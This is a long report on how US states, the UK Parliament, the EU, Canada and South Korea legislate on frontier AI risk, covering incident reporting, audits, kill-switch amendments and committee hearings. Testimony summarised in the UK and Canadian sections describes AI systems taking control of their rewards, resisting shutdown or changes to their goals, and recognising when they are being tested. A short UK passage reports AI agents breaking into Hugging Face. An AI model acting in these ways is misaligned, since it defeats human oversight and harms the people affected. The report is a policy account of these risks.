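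New York's governor can get a bill changed after it passes by signing it on the understanding that the legislature will then pass the changes she wants, known as chapter amendments. No rule requires legislators to keep such an agreement, but they always have, and Governor Kathy Hochul has used chapter amendments for about one bill in seven, according to MultiState (2025).

Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, eight days after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. In her memorandum, she objected that the act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). In March 2026 she signed the agreed amendments, which replaced much of the act's text with language from California's law. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*,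 attributed the retreat from the original text to pressure from the technology industry. An industry-funded political group later campaigned against Bores when he ran for Congress.

New York's final law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million, and it drops the prohibition on releasing dangerous models. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But the law keeps the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and gives the Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules. In that respect it is stronger than California's law, because a regulator can tighten its requirements without new legislation.

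### Illinois adds audits

Illinois went further in 2026, when its legislature passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, with broad support (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, gave Illinois as the leading example of states that legislated despite the president's warning. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July. According to the Springfield Business Journal, he said that Congress ought to pass similar legislation but that many there were "captive to special interests".

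Illinois's law uses the same thresholds as California's and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. Its main addition is a requirement, which California and New York had both dropped, that large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they are complying with the law. The auditors do not certify that a model is safe. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports.

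| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| State agency | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |

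Illinois and California both shorten their deadlines to 24 hours when a death or serious injury may be imminent. All three states would let a company comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, but Illinois would accept one only if it required audits at least as rigorous as its own. In June 2026 Michigan and Massachusetts were considering similar bills. Michigan's would require audits, while the Massachusetts bill, like SB 53, would only make companies disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

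### What the laws have produced so far

Outsiders cannot yet tell whether these laws make frontier AI safer. Only California's was in force during 2026, and the state's Office of Emergency Services keeps incident reports confidential. Starting on 1 January 2027, the office must send anonymised summaries to the legislature and the governor. Until then, nobody outside the state government can count the incidents that companies have reported or judge whether companies are leaving any out. The attorney general must send a similar summary of whistleblower reports. The attorney general would also have to sue to collect a penalty, and appears not to have done so by early December 2026.

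New York and Illinois copied much of the law's text, and so did the FRONTIER Act's sponsors. Ziosi and colleagues still list large gaps in how California will apply it. The state needs more people who can evaluate models, incident reports detailed enough to act on, and a response to AI that could automate its own research. Some contributors to the guide, which includes advice on how to check AI companies, have since joined Anthropic or OpenAI.

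### Which states legislate, and who votes yes

The most detailed study of state AI legislation, *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024), covers the years just before ChatGPT. It found 181 AI bills in state legislatures between 2018 and 2022, of which 27 became law. To learn what distinguished the states that adopted such laws, the researchers' main model follows each state until its first AI law and estimates how conditions such as unemployment or party control change the chance of adoption in a given year.

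States with higher unemployment were less likely to adopt an AI law. States with larger economies and states where Democrats controlled the whole government were more likely to adopt one, but the evidence for both was weak (significant only at the 10% level). The governor's party, the legislature's average ideology and a neighbouring state's example made no clear difference.

The study also found fewer adoptions when inflation was high. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators fear looking indifferent to voters' economic troubles. But they used national inflation, which is the same for every state in a given year, and had only a few years of data, so it is hard to separate the effect of inflation from that of other events in those years, including the pandemic.

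They then examined over 1,700 votes by individual legislators in 32 final roll calls from 2019 to 2022. Overall, Republicans were about 5 percentage points less likely than Democrats to vote yes. The gap came almost entirely from bills to protect consumers, such as limits on facial recognition or discriminatory algorithms. On those, the estimated chance of a yes vote was 99.8% for a Democrat and 84% for a Republican. More conservative legislators were also less likely to support these bills, even after accounting for party. There was no clear division on bills to promote the AI industry or economic growth.

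In one study, members of a committee with jurisdiction over a consumer protection bill were more likely to vote for it, although party and ideology had larger effects. Committee work may persuade members or give them a stake in the bill. Just as plausibly, legislators who already care about a subject may seek seats on the committee that handles it. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

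These estimates need care when applied to AI risk, because none of the bills studied resembled SB 1047. Bills that reach a final vote usually pass, so the estimates are also weak evidence about members who quietly stop bills earlier. The frontier laws fit the results for states well, since California, New York and Illinois all have large economies and Democratic governments. They fit the results for legislators less well, since California's Senate passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to none, with Republican support. But party conflict on AI votes was growing by 2022, and the federal dispute over state laws may have increased it since.

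### Should states act before Congress?

The best argument for state action is speed. California went from its first frontier AI bill to a law in about 20 months, and Illinois followed within another ten months. Congress held its first hearings before California's bill and still has no comparable law. A bill in a state under one party's control faces fewer obstacles than one that needs 60 votes in the US Senate. State laws can also have national effects, because a developer will probably find it easier to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center argues.

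The industry mainly objects that companies will have to follow conflicting rules. After a serious incident, a developer may have to notify three state agencies, one within 15 days and the others within 72 hours. That is a nuisance, but the developer can meet every deadline by reporting to all three agencies within 72 hours. The three laws were written to fit together, and none appears to require what another forbids. The objection would become much stronger if a dozen states set different safety tests, or if one state required a disclosure that another treated as a security breach.

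A more serious objection is that states lack expertise. California gave the job of receiving incident reports to an office better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes, after the industry objected to a specialist division. State officials have no counterpart to CAISI, which has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. But the staff of one California Assembly committee found flaws in SB 1047 that its drafters had missed, and New York's financial regulator already enforces cybersecurity rules on banks and insurers. States can write competent laws on disclosure and reporting, but judging whether a particular model could help someone make a pathogen is much harder, and the three laws mostly avoid it.

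CSIS argues that the states are useful laboratories and that their experience should shape a federal law, not be treated as an obstacle to one. So far, that experience mainly shows which bills can pass. Bills with shutdown duties and bans on dangerous releases failed or lost those provisions, while bills that resembled companies' existing practices became law. To learn which rules reduce risk, legislators would need states to try different rules and publish the results, but states have copied one another's text, partly to spare companies from conflicting duties. Illinois's audits are the most useful exception, because from 2028 legislators will be able to compare what auditors find there with what the same companies report about themselves in California.

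## How the UK Parliament has handled AI risk

Committees of MPs and peers have been asking for AI legislation since 2023, and Labour promised rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election. By autumn 2026 the government had not introduced a bill to keep that promise. Ministers control most of the time for bills in the House of Commons, so a committee that wants a law has to persuade them. Without ministers' help, Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced a short bill to create an AI regulator. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved later that month, and he had to start again in 2025.

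Parliament can still make ministers explain themselves in public, and it can propose amendments to bills the government already wants to pass. MPs and peers tried both in 2026.

### The inquiry of 2022 to 2024

The Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into the governance of AI in October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Greg Clark, a Conservative former business secretary, chaired the committee. More than 100 people and organisations sent written evidence, and the committee questioned researchers, companies and regulators in public.

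On 25 January 2023, two Oxford researchers told the committee that AI might cause human extinction. Michael Cohen, a doctoral student, compared training an AI system to training a dog with treats. The dog learns to do whatever earns a treat, but if it finds the treat cupboard, it can help itself. Cohen argued that a system much cleverer than people might take control of its own rewards and then stop anyone from interfering. He said such a system "could kill everyone". Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning, hoped that governments would see advanced AI as a danger comparable to nuclear weapons, because they might then agree to limit it.

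The committee's interim report of August 2023 listed this warning last among twelve "challenges", after subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright. The committee recommended including a "tightly-focused" AI bill in the King's Speech that November, which would set out the government's plans for the last session before the election. It feared that otherwise the European Union's rules would become the standard before Britain had its own.

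The King's Speech did not include an AI bill. The government replied that it would not rush to legislate and that existing regulators should apply general principles using the powers they had. In February 2024 it conceded that every country would eventually need AI laws, and gave regulators £10 million to prepare.

In its final report on 28 May 2024, two days before Parliament dissolved, the committee called that sum "clearly insufficient". It also wanted ministers to name any developer that refused to let the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) test a model before release. But it had become more cautious about legislation, and asked only that the next government be ready to act if regulators' powers proved inadequate.

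The inquiry probably had little influence on the government's two best-known steps on AI risk, the Bletchley Park summit and the AI Safety Institute, although both came within a year of the Oxford researchers' evidence. In April 2023 ministers announced the taskforce that became the institute, and in June they announced the summit, both before the committee had made any recommendations. The public warnings from leading AI researchers and company heads that spring are a more likely influence.

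### The bill that did not come

Labour's manifesto of June 2024 promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, had already said in February that he would force companies to share the results of their safety tests, so the promise did not come from the committee's final report, which was published about two weeks before the manifesto.

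In its first King's Speech, in July 2024, the new government was vaguer, saying only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". A public consultation was supposed to follow but was repeatedly delayed. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness quoted the government as saying that the bill would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's", and thought this too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT. In 2025 Kyle, by then technology secretary, postponed the bill to the next session and talked of a broader one that would also deal with copyright.

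By 8 January 2026 the government seemed to doubt that it wanted a single bill. That day Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, led a short debate in the Lords on a warning from the head of MI5 about AI systems that might "evade human oversight and control". Fairfax asked ministers to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban. The campaign group ControlAI had helped him with his speech.

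Hansard (2026), the official record, shows that most of the twelve peers who spoke before the minister shared at least some of his alarm. Baroness Bennett, a Green, was more sceptical and cited experts who think language models will never reach human-level intelligence. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, suggested an inquiry like the one Mary Warnock led on human embryology from 1982 to 1984. Warnock's group settled on a 14-day limit for research on embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only a couple of days, and the limit has lasted 40 years. A similar approach to AI would mean deciding what developers may build before they can build it.

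Lord Leong, replying for the government, said that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 frontier models and would distribute up to £15 million for research on keeping AI controllable. He also said that most AI should be regulated "at the point of use". Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, interrupted to ask whether this gave the developers of general models "a free pass". Leong answered that the government was still working out whether to regulate models, data or infrastructure. He added that he personally thought it would be very difficult to write one bill that covered everything.

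That objection is reasonable against a comprehensive AI law, but Labour had promised a narrow one. The peers could not force a vote on it, because this kind of debate ends without one.

### The human rights committee

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six MPs and six peers, questioned the government in more detail. Its inquiry into AI dealt mainly with discrimination, privacy and compensation for people harmed by AI systems, but it also took evidence on superintelligence.

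On 17 December 2025 the Joint Committee on Human Rights took evidence on AI regulation from two American professors. Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, told them he had just received an unsolicited copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book against building superintelligence, and asked how worried they were, from one to ten. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, answered "Eleven". Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the University of Pennsylvania, gave a four or a five but told members not to let that discourage them from listening to "the 11s". According to the transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), they agreed that technology companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves. Yampolskiy wanted governments to treat advanced AI like weapons of mass destruction, with bans and monitoring. Mollick thought nobody could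 predict most harms and that regulators should learn to react quickly.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave evidence on 25 February 2026. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked him which regulators could stop a company from releasing a dangerous AI system. He could point only to the conditions that data protection law sets for automated decisions. In most other areas, he said, regulators check after release whether a company has broken the law. She said three regulators had already admitted to the committee that they could not block a new AI product.

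Narayan answered that the AI Security Institute examines models before release and helps developers reduce the risks, but the institute has no legal right to see a model. Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, attended as a guest and asked whether the government would establish the institute in law. Narayan said he saw no need, because its access to unreleased models was already the best in the world, but that he would keep the question under review. Four months later, the US House Science Committee voted unanimously to put the institute's American counterpart, CAISI, into law.

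In the earlier inquiry, in 2023, the predecessor of Onwurah's committee had asked the government to work out where existing regulation failed to cover AI. When Onwurah asked about this request two and a half years later, Narayan said he had "not seen a single look" at the gaps across all of AI, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). His own department had found one gap, concerning chatbots and online safety, and was seeking powers to close it. He could not say whether regulators outside his department had looked for gaps.

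In a report published on 14 September 2026, the human rights committee called for an AI bill and a single regulator. It argued that the law lets powerful developers pass liability to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including a ban on AI that infers people's emotions and a duty on developers to look for risks to human rights.

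The evidence on superintelligence seems to have had little influence on the main message of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Its summary concentrates on equality, privacy and the right to a remedy, with examples such as facial recognition and the profiling of prisoners. But a regulator with authority over developers would also help against accidents and loss of control. The committee's new chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, wanted such a regulator to cover "the entire AI supply chain" and to have the power to enforce its rules. The government had two months to respond.

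### Dependence on American models

The Commons science committee spent much of 2026 on a different danger, that Britain might lose access to foreign AI. In June Onwurah told MPs that the US government had withdrawn foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Her committee cited the restrictions as evidence in its 7 July report on science diplomacy, which it had been working on since April 2025. The Oxford Martin School quotes the committee's warning that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies". According to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026), the committee wanted an "over-arching plan" for technological sovereignty.

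Ministers thought they already had an approach to sovereignty. Narayan had told the human rights committee that it meant "strategic leverage", which a country gets by securing enough chips, buying from several suppliers and building some of the technology itself. Computer Weekly reported that the science committee found this approach inadequate. The government had also refused, on national security grounds, to list the capabilities it wanted Britain to have, and the committee complained that this left the government's aims unclear, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

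The day after the report, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told the committee that she was proud of a £500 million fund for British AI companies and a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware. Leong had already described the fund in January, and ministers had announced the hardware plan in June, so the report did not prompt either.

Dependence matters for AI risk because a government that cannot do without a company's models is in a weak position to make demands of that company. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, had argued in the January debate that AI becomes unsafe when a state relies on systems it can "neither inspect nor exit". The AI Security Institute mostly tests American models, so a similar restriction could in principle also deny its staff access to them.

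At the same hearing, Kendall criticised how slowly Parliament legislates, saying it was "just not good enough" that the Online Safety Act had taken eight years from the first proposal and was still not fully in force. When Emily Darlington, a Labour MP, suggested a standing committee to keep such laws up to date, Kendall said she was prepared to look at anything that preserved parliamentary scrutiny. The exchange is in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026).

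### Amendment NC12

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules on protecting essential services from hackers, gave MPs a chance to propose a law on AI emergencies without waiting for an AI bill. Before he chaired the human rights committee, Sobel proposed New Clause 12 (NC12) with help from ControlAI. The clause would have let ministers take "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one.

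Under the text in the UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), the secretary of state would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- something had compromised an important computer network or information system;
- an AI system in use had caused or contributed to this;
- the result was a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

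The secretary of state would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown and try to arrange a debate in each House. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular emergency exercises. An operator that ignored these rules would have committed an offence. If the government had switched off a company's systems to enforce the rules, the company could have asked the High Court to reverse the decision or award compensation. Ministers would also have published a report every six months on possible causes of an AI emergency, including "superintelligent AI".

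NC12 was more limited than the press's name for it, a "kill switch", suggests. It would have allowed, but not required, ministers to create the powers through later regulations, so a government that disliked the idea could have left it unused. It also defined an AI system in use as one available to many people in Britain or to essential services, so a model that escaped from a developer's private test would probably not have counted. The US FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the commerce secretary restrict a model that its developer was using only internally.

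Eleven other MPs sponsored NC12: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. Two of them, the Conservative George Freeman and Labour's Samantha Niblett, sat on the science committee. Swayne also sponsored it. He had heard Yampolskiy's evidence six months earlier, but he already had the book by then and ControlAI was briefing MPs throughout this period, so the hearing may not have affected his decision.

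MPs debated NC12 on 16 June 2026 together with many other amendments. According to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Onwurah spoke for her own proposals, on large retailers, cloud companies and foreign-made components, and did not mention NC12. MPs voted on only three amendments, none of them NC12. The government defeated all three, the closest by 162 to 246, according to a summary from Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), so a vote on NC12 would almost certainly have failed. The bill then passed the Commons without a vote.

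### The government's own clause

In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. When the bill reached the Lords, Clement-Jones proposed a similar amendment on emergency powers and called it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

On 4 September, Onwurah wrote to Narayan about the break-in. She asked about incident reports, how confident he was in developers' own safety tests, and whether voluntary commitments "remain sufficient" or the government was considering new laws. The letter, from the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, also raised a possible conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, who chairs the public research funder ARIA and used to advise the prime minister on AI, had accepted a lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to stay on as ARIA's chair.

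Within about a week, the government publicly rejected the kill switch. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This is a good argument against relying on a British shutdown power to contain a model that criminals can run abroad. It is weaker when an AI system inside a British data centre is disrupting hospitals or the power grid, because switching off that data centre might stop the attack.

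On 19 October the government proposed an AI clause of its own. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause would help officials find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, but the details would come later, in regulations, after consultation with industry. In the critical comment piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

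If Smith is right, the clause would mean that a company could no longer simply refuse to let the government examine a model, as companies can under voluntary agreements. But the clause is still not the law that Labour promised. It deals with cyber risks, and companies would have no new duties until ministers wrote the regulations.

It is hard to say who deserves credit for the clause. By October ministers had heard from Sobel and his co-sponsors, Clement-Jones, Onwurah's committee and the human rights committee, and the Hugging Face break-in had given them a reason to act regardless. The clause appears to omit the shutdown power that NC12's supporters wanted. It is closer to another June amendment, which would have required officials to send technical details of AI-related incidents to the AI Security Institute within 72 hours. MPs had not voted on either amendment. The campaign for a kill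 switch may still have helped by keeping attention on AI in a bill the government was already trying to pass, so that ministers did not have to find time for a new one.

### Who questions the AI minister now

The Burnham government disrupted this scrutiny when it abolished the science department in the summer of 2026. Onwurah addressed her September letter to a minister who by then attended Cabinet and worked for both the Cabinet Office and the enlarged business department. Liam Byrne's business committee now has the main responsibility for questioning him, because the official remit of Onwurah's committee has shrunk.

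The change brings some advantages. Narayan has more influence in government than he had as a junior minister, and Byrne's committee can look at AI safety together with the industrial policy that competes with it. But some of the work may be lost. Kendall had promised Onwurah's committee legislation to fill any gaps in AI regulation, and Onwurah had kept asking for the analysis that would find them. Kendall's department no longer exists, and a different committee is now mainly responsible for pursuing the promise.

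## How the European, Canadian and South Korean parliaments have handled AI risk

In the European Parliament, Canada's House of Commons and South Korea's National Assembly, the same committee can hold hearings and amend bills. The choice of committee therefore matters more than in Britain, where the committees that questioned ministers about AI could not amend bills. The European Parliament put its internal market and civil liberties committees jointly in charge of its AI law. Canada's bill went to an industry committee and South Korea's to the science committee. The EU and South Korea now have laws that cover frontier AI. Canada's bill lapsed, and the House of Commons ethics committee later held hearings on superintelligence without a bill before it.

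### Two lead committees in Europe

Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can formally propose an EU law. The Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, must then agree on the same text. A lead committee handles most of the Parliament's work on a proposal and appoints a rapporteur, a member who drafts amendments and later negotiates with the Council.

The European Parliament set up a special committee on AI in June 2020, before the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. The committee had 33 members and could study AI but not amend laws. In its final report, it covered health, climate policy, jobs and security, and warned that Europe was falling behind in AI. The Parliament adopted the report in May 2022 by 495 votes to 34. The committee may have influenced the AI Act mainly through its chair, the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache, who became one of the act's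 two rapporteurs.

Committees spent much of 2021 disputing which of them should lead on the act. The Commission had written it largely as a product safety law, with checks before sale, which suited the internal market committee. But the act would also restrict police use of facial recognition, a subject for the civil liberties committee. In December the leaders of the Parliament's political groups put both committees in charge. Tudorache represented the civil liberties committee, and Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, the internal market committee.

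The committee on industry, research and energy is the Parliament's closest equivalent to a science committee, but it had a smaller role. It wrote an opinion and led on a few provisions, such as those on cybersecurity and small companies. STOA, the Parliament's technology panel, has no power over bills.

### How the largest models came into the act

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act classified AI systems by use, so a system that screened job applicants counted as high-risk and a spam filter did not. This left a gap for general-purpose models, which have no single use. Member governments began to discuss the gap before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Council's position that December would have let the Commission set rules for such models later.

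In May 2023 the two lead committees wrote duties into the act itself. Their text required the developer of any "foundation model", a large model that others can adapt to many tasks, to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy before selling it. The committees approved the text by 84 votes to 7, and the full Parliament followed in June. The text had no computing threshold, so a small company developing a foundation model would have had the same duties as OpenAI.

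The Parliament, Council and Commission then negotiated in private. In October 2023 they were moving towards placing stricter duties on only the most capable models. In November France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules on foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany did not want to burden their promising AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The Parliament's officials walked out of one meeting in protest. The final deal, in December, kept binding duties but reserved the heaviest for models with "systemic risk".

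The duties on general-purpose models exist in large part because the committees' negotiators refused to drop them. The tiers and the threshold came out of the bargaining with governments.

A model has systemic risk if it is among the most capable and could cause serious harm on a large scale, for example to public health or security. The act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold as training methods improve, whereas officials under the American FRONTIER Act could only raise theirs. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold and may argue that its model is harmless enough to be exempt.

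The developer of such a model must:

- evaluate it, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to comply with the law. It requires every signatory to assess the risk of loss of control, along with the risks of cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. It also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some injuries. Meta refused to sign the code, but the law's duties still apply to it.

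The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No American state has powers this strong over frontier developers. But the duties depend on a company placing a model on the European market, so they generally don't cover models used only internally. The FRONTIER Act would cover internal use.

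### The timetable changes

The act took effect in stages from August 2024. Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Most of the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, were originally due to start in August 2026.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules. The technical standards that were supposed to show companies how to follow the law in practice were not ready, which Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives as one reason for the delay. It lists the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into products.

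The internal market and civil liberties committees again took the lead. They approved the delay on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, and added a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted in European Parliament*. The civil liberties committee wanted the ban in return for the delay. Its rapporteur, Michael McNamara, called the ban "a key part of the Parliament's mandate" in a statement reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

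Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the postponed deadlines. The EU took eight months to delay part of the original act, compared with more than three years to pass it.

The delay matters more for discrimination and consumer safety than for AI risk. The amendments left the provisions on general-purpose models unchanged, as the law firm Heuking (2026) points out, so the developers of the largest models got no extra time.

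### Why Canada's bill lapsed

Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, but would have left ministers to define that term later in regulations. The commissioner enforcing it would have worked in the industry ministry, which also promotes AI companies.

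The act was the last of three parts of a larger bill, C-27. The other two would have rewritten the privacy law for businesses and created a tribunal to hear privacy cases. The Commons sent the whole bill to its industry and technology committee in April 2023, and hearings began that September. On the first day the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told members he would propose substantial amendments. The committee did not receive the full text of the AI amendments until late November. They added duties for general-purpose systems and defined the categories of high-impact systems. Witnesses who had prepared comments on the original bill found that the government was replacing much of it.

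Even the revised text left much to future regulations. Antoine Guilmain, a privacy lawyer, later counted at least 70 references to them in about 20 pages, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence, Number 019* (2025).

The committee began voting on amendments in spring 2024, starting with the privacy provisions, and got stuck there, largely over the proposed tribunal. The Liberal government had no majority on the committee, so it could not force the bill through. Critics of the AI part wanted to split it off and start again, while the government wanted to keep the bill whole. In a Commons debate that October, opposition members complained about the delays and that the bill did not address facial recognition, according to a summary on openparliament.ca (2024).

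By then a dispute over government documents was also holding up most business in the Commons, so the bill would have struggled to pass even if the committee had finished. On 6 January 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and ended the parliamentary session, so all unfinished government bills lapsed.

The AI act failed in the industry committee, though the committee never rejected it. The government had put a vague proposal on a new subject behind a contentious privacy reform, then rewritten it halfway through. A science committee would have had the same trouble with the bill.

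### Superintelligence at the ethics committee

The Commons next discussed AI risk seriously in its committee on access to information, privacy and ethics. Luc Thériault, a Bloc Québécois member, proposed a study of AI and its regulation, and the committee agreed to it on 17 September 2025. He told colleagues that it "blew me away" to read a statement by leading AI scientists that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. ControlAI says its work led to the hearings (Miotti, 2026).

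Canadian committees can choose their own studies, and an opposition member always chairs the ethics committee. That made the ethics committee a good place to raise a subject that was not a government priority. But it had no AI bill before it, so it could only question witnesses and make recommendations.

On 26 November 2025 the committee heard from Guilmain and Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. Bourgon said that developers train modern AI systems without understanding how they work inside, and cannot reliably give them the goals they intend. He argued that a capable system would tend to avoid being switched off whatever its goal, because it could not achieve that goal once off. For the same reason, it would tend to gather resources and resist changes to its goals. He said that companies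 had begun to see crude versions of this behaviour in tests, but that newer models increasingly recognised when they were being tested, which made good results harder to trust.

Bourgon wanted governments to build an "off-switch", the technical and legal ability to halt work on the most powerful systems if they later agreed to. He did not ask Canada to stop AI development alone, because other countries would carry on. He also suggested that the Commons ask the heads of AI companies to testify under oath.

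Guilmain thought legislators should first find out what existing privacy, copyright and liability laws covered. He said he could not define superintelligence and doubted that Parliament should put a moratorium on something it could not define. Anyone drafting a ban faces this difficulty, though a law can regulate a measurable stand-in, as the European act does with computing power.

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture testified to the ethics committee on 1 December (*Evidence, Number 020*, 2025). In January the committee heard from Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada (*Evidence, Number 024*, 2026). Another panel included the researcher Steven Adler, ControlAI's chief executive Andrea Miotti, and Etienne Brisson of the Human Line project, which collects cases of people harmed by chatbots (openparliament.ca).

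### Three witnesses, three remedies

At the hearing of 2 February 2026, people who all considered superintelligence extremely dangerous disagreed with one another. David Krueger, a machine learning professor in Montreal, thought superintelligence was about five years away. He wanted countries to stop building advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, because the supply chain is concentrated enough for this to work. He said existing tests "can show that an AI system is dangerous" but cannot show that one is safe.

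Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute asked for less drastic measures. Aguirre wanted to prohibit superintelligence until the public supported building it and scientists broadly agreed that developers could control it. He would let companies build specialised tools in the meantime, such as ones for detecting cancer. Tegmark wanted AI companies to prove that their products did more good than harm before selling them, as drug companies do. "I'm not talking about a pause on AI at all," he said, a few minutes after Krueger had called for an immediate stop to developing more powerful systems. The committee's *Evidence, Number 025* (2026) records the exchange.

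A test before sale protects customers, but a company could lose control of a model before trying to sell it. Krueger's limit on chips would apply earlier, but it would also prevent many harmless uses and would have little chance of working unless the United States and China agreed.

Members mostly asked practical questions. Michael Barrett, a Conservative, asked for the "minimum, non-negotiable safety guardrails" that Canada should require before anyone deployed an advanced model. Aguirre answered that an independent body should test the model first. Leslie Church, a Liberal, asked how one set of rules could cover so many industries and whether anyone was writing a model code for legislators. Tegmark suggested beginning with child safety, which had the most political support, and adding national security risks later. Aguirre said the problem was circular, because few organisations will build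 the capacity to test models until a law creates demand for it.

Thériault asked whether inspectors could verify an international agreement. Aguirre said yes, because advanced chips could report how much work they were doing and could include a remote shutdown. Thériault then asked what the committee could do to start negotiations, and the chair allowed ten seconds for the answer. Aguirre said Canada could take a public position, but the race would end only when the United States and China each decided that superintelligence was against its own interests.

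Other members were more doubtful. At the November hearing Gabriel Hardy, a Conservative, recalled that people had once predicted disaster from fast cars and the internet, and asked what was different this time. Bourgon replied that some warnings had been right, such as those about nuclear weapons, and that no earlier machine could have taken over the work of inventing new machines. Another member, who had used AI for 30 years, asked whether governments should regulate how people use it instead of how companies develop it. Linda Lapointe, a Liberal, pointed out in February that the committee had heard from only one woman.

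Lapointe's remark points to a wider problem with the witness list, which is that most of the witnesses named here work for organisations that exist to warn about AI or make it safer. Their agreement is weak evidence that AI researchers in general share the scientific consensus that Thériault thought was "becoming clearer with each committee sitting".

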